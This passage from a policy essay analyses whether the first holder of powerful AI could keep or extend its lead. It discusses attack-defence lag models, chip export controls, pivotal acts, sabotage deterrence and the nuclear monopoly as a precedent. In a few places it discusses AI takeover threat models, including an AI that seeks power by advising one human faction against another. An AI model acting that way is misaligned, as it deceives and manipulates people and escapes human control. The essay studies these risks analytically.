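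A short lead is therefore worth most where the leader can act within months and without factories, above all in cyberattacks and persuasion. It could also matter if AI suddenly changed which resources were valuable. Christiano imagined a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01 percent to 90 percent because everyone realises what its research is worth. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

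One participant in the same discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI trying to take over could find allies too, by advising one human faction against another. That seems right, and the first holder could do the same, but the allies would then have bargaining power.

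### Lag, attack and defence

Philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein offer a framework for estimating how many superintelligent AIs to expect. They call an outcome with one such AI unipolar and an outcome with several multipolar. In the simplest version, the first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. Only one survives if

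attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 90 days to prepare and a defence takes 25. A rival 120 days behind won't have its defence ready until day 145, so it loses. A rival 60 days behind is ready on day 85 and survives. (Whether a leader could actually disable its rivals is a separate question.)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then replace the fixed times with probabilities. If the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with little uncertainty about each, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 percent. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance at 92 percent or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour high figures. Defence may take longer than attack because a hacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but defenders may gain the advantage once they invest enough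 to find most of the flaws.

The length of the takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both AIs have to go through it before they can act. Its shape cancels out too, which contradicts Bostrom's example of the leader who pulls away after the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get this result by assuming that a finished defence always works, however much stronger the attacker is. They accept that the result would change if a defence's odds of working depended on relative capability. Those odds surely would depend on it between a superintelligence and a system that had barely reached human level, so the gap formula would matter again in that case.

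More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat all of them. A leader with a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals has a 59 percent chance of beating all five, if the attacks are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. That uncertainty is realistic because developers use new models in-house before announcing them, so none can be certain what the others have.

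The framework counts AIs that seek power for themselves, and it assumes they don't bargain. The number of human principals could be higher or lower than the number of AIs. One surviving AI might follow the instructions of several governments, or several AIs might belong to one company.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they are not an independent measurement. The company also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

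The two findings are consistent. If the 26 percent is a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead and makes possible some projects that nobody would otherwise have tried. But AI could take on much of a laboratory's work before the pace increased dramatically.

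The same arithmetic makes it risky to take much comfort from the September result. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 80 percent it goes five times as fast, and at 90 percent ten times. AI's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so it could reach these higher levels quite soon, though the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest.

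Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more dramatic account in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also in September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He may be right that this loop exists, but it can exist and still be weak, as it would be at r = 0.3. Anthropic's own measurement suggests that it was still fairly weak in the summer of 2026. If the loop is speeding up several companies at once, as he suggests, a follower's lag can shrink too.

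A leader that wants to stay in charge has a reason not to go as fast as it can, because each new system has to follow the leader's instructions as reliably as the last. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of the first ten do is about 60 percent. The leader can check each system carefully before letting it design the next, but checking takes time, and a rival two months behind could use that time to catch up.

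### Whether chips and power hold back the leader or the followers

AI can't speed up some of the physical work. Developers have to train new models and test ideas on real chips, and experiments take time to run however quickly an AI thinks of them. If waiting for experiments takes up 40 percent of a research project, the project can never go more than 2.5 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Training a large model takes months, so a leader four months ahead might complete only one extra generation of models. The leader can improve the software around a model much faster, because that doesn't require retraining.

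These limits make g smaller, which keeps the gap small. But the followers need chips and electricity too, and most have less of both. This becomes a bigger handicap once AI does the research. Today, a laboratory with few chips can partly compensate by hiring talented people. It couldn't do so if the best researchers were programs, because the number it could run would depend on how many chips it had.

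Suppose the leader can run a million AI researchers, and a rival steals the weights but has only 19 percent as many chips, which is roughly how China's high-end AI computing compares with America's. The rival can run 190,000 of the same researchers. If the pace of research rises with the square root of their number, the rival works at about 44 percent of the leader's pace. Work that takes the leader a year takes the rival about 28 months, so a lag of four months grows to about 20, even though both have the same system.

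This calculation applies to a follower that is short of chips, but Google has plenty, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have enough to stay level with the other. A leader also needs many of its chips to serve customers, while a follower with few customers can use nearly all of its chips for research. A leader with large revenues can outbid poorer rivals for the next year's supply, but it can't buy more chips than manufacturers produce, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build.

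If limits on chips and power eventually stop the leader's acceleration, followers may be able to narrow the gap again. Suppose the leader's capability grows eightfold a year, then at a rate of a thousandfold a year for six months while AI finds the best ways to use existing chips, then eightfold a year again once it has found most of them. A rival goes through the same phases four months later. When the leader's fast phase begins, the leader is twice as capable as the rival, and four months into that phase it is ten times as capable. The ratio stays at ten for two months, then falls back to two by the tenth month after the fast phase began.

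The leader in this example is more than five times as capable as its rival for about five and a half months. That is too little time to build an industrial economy the rival couldn't match, but it may be enough to break into the rival's computers or persuade a government to shut the rival down.

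## Whether the first holder could stop others from having one

A first holder with a lead of only a few months could use that time to stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The lead wouldn't need to keep growing, because no rival would be left to catch up. The holder's methods could range from refusing to sell chips to destroying other people's data centres.

### The case for striking early

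In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that being able to direct AI systems reliably could itself lead to disaster. He expects the people who run AI projects to build systems that follow their own orders, partly because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Unless someone prevents it, more and more people will have such a system. Sooner or later one of them will tell their system to hide, build self-replicating factories somewhere remote, improve itself and attack. Herd thinks that whoever does this first will probably win, so each holder has a reason to attack before the others do.

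The number of holders matters a great deal on this view. If each of n holders has a chance p of ordering such an attack in any year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does so for T years is

(1 − p)ⁿᵀ.

With p = 0.001, the chance of getting through 20 years without an attack is about 90 percent with five holders and about one in 22,000 with five hundred. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely.

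An early holder's obvious remedy is to stop others from getting a system at all. AI safety researchers call a single decisive step of this kind a pivotal act. Herd at first expected the early holders not to attempt one. He reasoned that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first system won't have miraculous weapons. It would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage them and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lose their nerve. Two days and many comments later, Herd thought the danger of letting such systems spread was so obvious that the first holders would probably try to prevent it, even at considerable risk.

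Herd's argument starts from something like the multiplicity thesis but gives a reason to doubt it. If the holders understand where the spread of AI leads, they have a strong motive to stop it.

One reader noticed a conflict between two of Herd's premises. To win, the first attack must stop everyone else from building a system, because otherwise a new rival can appear next year. But if an attack can do that, a pivotal act was feasible all along. Herd replied that an act can be feasible and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people would put it off and the worst holder would have the fewest qualms.

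Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, brings the attacker a gain G and does harm H to other people. The attacker gives that harm a weight w, so attacking looks worthwhile when

sG > wH.

Let s = 0.5, G = 100 and H = 1,000. A holder who cares about other people's losses as much as their own gains (w = 1) compares sG = 50 with wH = 1,000 and does nothing. One who cares a hundredth as much (w = 0.01) compares 50 with 10 and attacks. But if the harm H falls to 40, perhaps because software alone can disable the rival projects, both attack. Herd's reply is therefore strongest if prevention requires bombs. If a quiet and nearly harmless method exists, the more careful holder may use it first.

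Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage, because defenders' AI can multiply resources just as fast. Herd answered that the most ruthless holder would be the first to go all out, and that it is easier to release a lot of energy than to withstand it. He conceded that the real balance is unknown. His point about energy applies to nuclear weapons but less to computers, where a defender can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. A hidden factory large enough to win a war would also need power and raw materials and give off heat, so several governments with capable AI might well find it.

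### Critch's objection to planning for a monopoly

Critch accepts the logic of a first system that blocks all others but considers it politically crazy. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argues that any team large enough to win the race will probably include dissidents who don't want to take over the world, and that people outside the team will resist too. He adds that a group that announces such a plan alienates everyone it might want to work with on reducing the risk of extinction.

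He also fears that a laboratory planning a safe takeover might wrongly think it had found a way. If ten laboratories were planning one, and each had a 5 percent chance of making that error, the chance that at least one would make it is about 40 percent. He wouldn't worry about one of the ten succeeding if they were each working out principles that all AI could follow.

These are good reasons for a company to reject the plan, but they may not restrain a government, which can hide the purpose of the work from its staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. In July 1945, 70 of its scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published surrender terms, but the petition never reached him.

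A government could also describe its aim as protecting national security by keeping a dangerous technology from an adversary, rather than as taking over the world. The United States already gives this reason for restricting exports of advanced chips, and politicians in both main parties support the restrictions.

### What chip controls slow down

The US government began broadly restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later (Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the new rule. It later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, apply to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

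The controls exploit China's weakness in making AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of these chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

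Chinese companies have made up for much of this with foreign chips. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the Institute for Progress estimated in October that China gets 24 percent of its AI computing by renting Nvidia chips in other countries and another 22 percent from smuggled chips. The renting was legal. Prosecutors say one company bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. The company showed a visiting American official dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

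Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is wide because investigators only see smuggling that fails or leaves a trace.

The US government has itself approved more than that. Reuters reports that it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those chips may not all have been delivered, but the approvals show that the government doesn't put stopping China from having AI above every other goal. It has to weigh American chip companies' interest in the revenue against the lead it hopes to protect.

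BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, tightened the policy with a rule against remote access that took effect on 19 November. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed earlier.

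Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The number of export-control officers stationed abroad should rise from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026.

If the rule and the new officers worked perfectly, China would lose both its rented and its smuggled computing and keep 54 percent of what it has now. By the catch-up formula given earlier, its developers would then need an extra ln(1/0.54)/ln(e) years to match a given system, where e is the factor by which the computing requirement falls each year. That is about seven months if e is three, four months if it is six, and two months if it is sixty. Chinese models are already about six or seven months behind, so perfect enforcement might at most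 double the lag.

The effect is larger if controls also stop China's computing from growing. In the earlier calculation at the threefold rate, fourfold yearly growth in computing cut the lag by more than half. Chip controls could therefore matter more over five years than over one, unless China learns to make good chips in the meantime.

The controls also limit the use of AI less than its development. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, points out that open models reduce the computing power a company needs to use AI. Chinese factories can then gather valuable data from using AI even without the best chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the controls with those the Western allies coordinated during the Cold War, which delayed their adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it.

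In December 2026 the remote-access rule was in force but unsettled. BIS was accepting comments until 19 January, and companies that already leased a lot of restricted computing to Chinese customers had until February to get a licence or drop them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law lets BIS regulate the renting of computing power, because the bureau had previously advised that such rentals fell outside its rules. According to the announcement, the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Officials were still considering licences for the H200 case by case. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according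 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### Secrets and licences

A first holder can also keep its methods and weights secret. Secrecy slows copying, but events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is unreliable protection. The leading American developers stayed close to one another in capability despite their secrecy, and Chinese developers allegedly got around it by distillation.

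For a time, American law supported this secrecy. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the January 2025 rule imposed new export controls on closed model weights. A developer could still publish a model for everyone. Weights are the easiest part of an AI system to copy, but the November 2026 rule removed the control on them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Meanwhile, the government tightened its rules for chips.

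A licensing system would instead make developers get permission before they train or run a powerful model. It could stop a law-abiding company from becoming a second holder in the same country, but it would not apply abroad unless other governments adopted it. Any limit on computing also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a government requires a licence for training runs as large as this year's biggest, and the computing needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, then in three years an unlicensed developer could match this year's best model with less than half a percent of the computing.

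One participant in the discussion of Herd's post proposed building the licence into the chip. Each chip would stop working without a regular supply of single-use codes, which the countries in a treaty would issue together, so stealing a data centre would be pointless. Herd doubted that such a lock would hold against engineers working for a state, and thought enough unrestricted chips might already exist to build a very powerful system once methods improve. Current practice is far less ambitious. Nvidia offers customers software that can detect which country a chip is in, but Reuters reports that the company opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

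No American law requires a licence to train a powerful model, and one looks unlikely soon. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

### An agreement to admit no more holders

If the first holder can't stop its strongest rival, the two might still agree to keep everyone else out. Herd has some hope that a few holders with similar values could jointly block further systems, and he suggests they might win other governments' consent by sharing the benefits widely. When a reader suggested a plan for dividing the enormous wealth AI could create, Herd thought it might reduce the temptation to strike first, at least among a few holders.

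Such an agreement slows countries and companies that depend on its members for chips, money or protection. Its weakness is that each member has allies and customers it may want to supply. A member that secretly supplies an ally gains influence, while the other members bear most of the added danger. These transfers are hard to detect because software leaves few traces when it crosses a border.

The United States and China have started to talk, but on a much narrower subject. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent listed the aims as preventing misunderstandings,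 sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement included this. As of early December, neither government had announced any agreement on who else may have powerful AI. The two governments were still trying to get ahead of each other, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of the best open models, so a pact to exclude others is hard to imagine for now.

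### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly

A rival that can't build its own system in time may still be able to wreck the first holder's. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

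"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that states have good reason to stop a rival from monopolising powerful AI. If one state built AI far beyond human ability, other states would be at its mercy if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals would therefore interfere early, starting with spying, moving on to cyberattacks that covertly sabotage training runs, and bombing data centres if nothing else worked. Because each state expects this from the others, none makes an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

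The theory depends on a rival's noticing the bid, deciding to act and succeeding. Let those chances be d, a and s, each given the one before. Then the rival stops the bid with probability q = das. If success is worth G to the first holder and being stopped costs it K, the threat deters only when

qK > (1 − q)G.

With a 70 percent chance of detection, a 50 percent chance that the rival dares to act and a 60 percent chance that the sabotage works, q is 0.21. The first holder is deterred only if its loss from being stopped would be almost four times the value of a monopoly. Losing some data centres would be a much smaller loss than losing the chance to dominate the world, so on these numbers it would go ahead.

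Critics have disputed all three chances. Detection is difficult because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't see what its chips are doing. A decisive advance might be a better training method known to thirty people. A breakthrough could also stay hidden for months while its developer uses it in-house before release. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that spies are good at finding out what thirty people know, and that information leaks from the leading laboratories.

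Deciding to act would be harder than in nuclear deterrence, where a state retaliates for an unmistakable attack. Here it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what another country's programmers were about to achieve. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a war between nuclear powers over a project that might have failed anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other which steps would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities. The new incident channel might help a little, but neither government has publicly said what kind of AI project it would attack.

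It is also unclear how long sabotage would work. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A developer with copies of its weights in several places could recover from losing one site even faster, though replacing the chips would take a long time. Repeated sabotage might hold a project back, but the victim would learn from each attack how to hide the project better.

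This kind of deterrence supports the multiplicity thesis only indirectly. If it worked, it could prevent one state from getting a monopoly, but it wouldn't give anyone else a system. The result might be two or three great powers that advance at about the same pace and watch each other closely. Weaker states couldn't credibly threaten sabotage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* separately recommends keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors. The first holder could also use the same methods against a follower, which would be the pivotal act Herd discusses.

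### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. That period is the best precedent for a first holder that knew others would want what it had.

The United States had not developed the bomb entirely alone. Under an agreement signed in Quebec in 1943, British scientists joined the American project, and each government promised not to use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. This gave Britain a formal veto over American use of it. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Most members didn't know about the Quebec agreement. The ban led Britain, until then a junior partner, to build its own bomb. It started a programme in January 1947, gave up its veto a year later and tested a bomb in October 1952.

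The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mining onwards. The authority could punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. Once the system worked, the Americans would destroy their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. That December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but without Soviet agreement it was never put into effect. Each side would have had to make itself vulnerable before it could be sure the other would do its part, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

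The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than a week earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. The Soviet bomb closely copied the American design used at Nagasaki, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed secrets from the American laboratory there to Moscow.

A participant in the discussion of Herd's post cited the American nuclear monopoly as evidence against a pivotal act, because the United States arguably could have kept it by force and didn't. Some Americans called for a preventive war. But in 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, didn't know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were and faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe. Its restraint may therefore have come as much from the limits of a small arsenal as from reluctance to attack. An AI that could find and disable every rival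 project over the internet would make the choice much easier for its holder.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. No country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

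The existing holders helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly all other states promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to eventual disarmament. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on it for protection, to drop their weapons programmes. But the United States did not stop China. Kennedy's officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but no attack followed, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

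NATO gave some countries another reason not to build their own nuclear bombs. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and most of these countries train their own pilots to drop them. American forces guard the bombs in peacetime, and allied pilots could use them only with the American president's permission, though the host government could refuse to let its pilots fly. The first holder of a powerful AI system could similarly give its allies generous access to the system on its own computers, which would weaken their reasons to build one themselves.

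The American nuclear monopoly was brief because a large, determined state wanted to end it. Nuclear weapons then spread slowly, mostly because smaller states found them hard to acquire, especially when countries they depended on objected. If AI follows the same pattern, a few others will soon have systems of their own. The multiplicity thesis would then be correct, but most of the world would still have no independent system.

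### What software changes

The nuclear pattern is largely due to the material that bombs require. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country that wants more of either has to make it in large, specialised plants. AI chips resemble this material in some ways, but a model's weights have little in common with it.

| | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more | Large plants and years of work | A few very advanced factories | Copying a file |
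| Noticing a theft | Some of the stock is missing | Some chips are missing, if anyone checks | The original is still there |
| Amount needed | Nearly constant, because physics sets a minimum | Falls each year for a given capability | One copy |
| Ordinary buyers | Very few | Companies in every industry | Anyone with suitable chips |

A stolen AI model could be put to use much sooner than stolen nuclear designs. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch company, took home designs for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1970s. Pakistan still needed about ten years to build the plants and make enough material for a weapon. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model could run it the same day if they had a suitable server.

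Inspectors would also find AI harder to monitor than nuclear material. They can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that recommends videos. Chips have so many legitimate uses that governments can't treat every large buyer as a suspect. The November rule, for example, exempts social media and other commercial uses, though some of the Chinese companies that rent chips for those purposes also build advanced models.

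Controls on computing are therefore better at limiting who can train new powerful systems than who can use existing ones. A server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company more than ninety of these servers and stay under the threshold in the American rule. That many servers would be too few to train a leading model, but a small group that had obtained a copy of one could use them to run it around the clock without its owner's permission.
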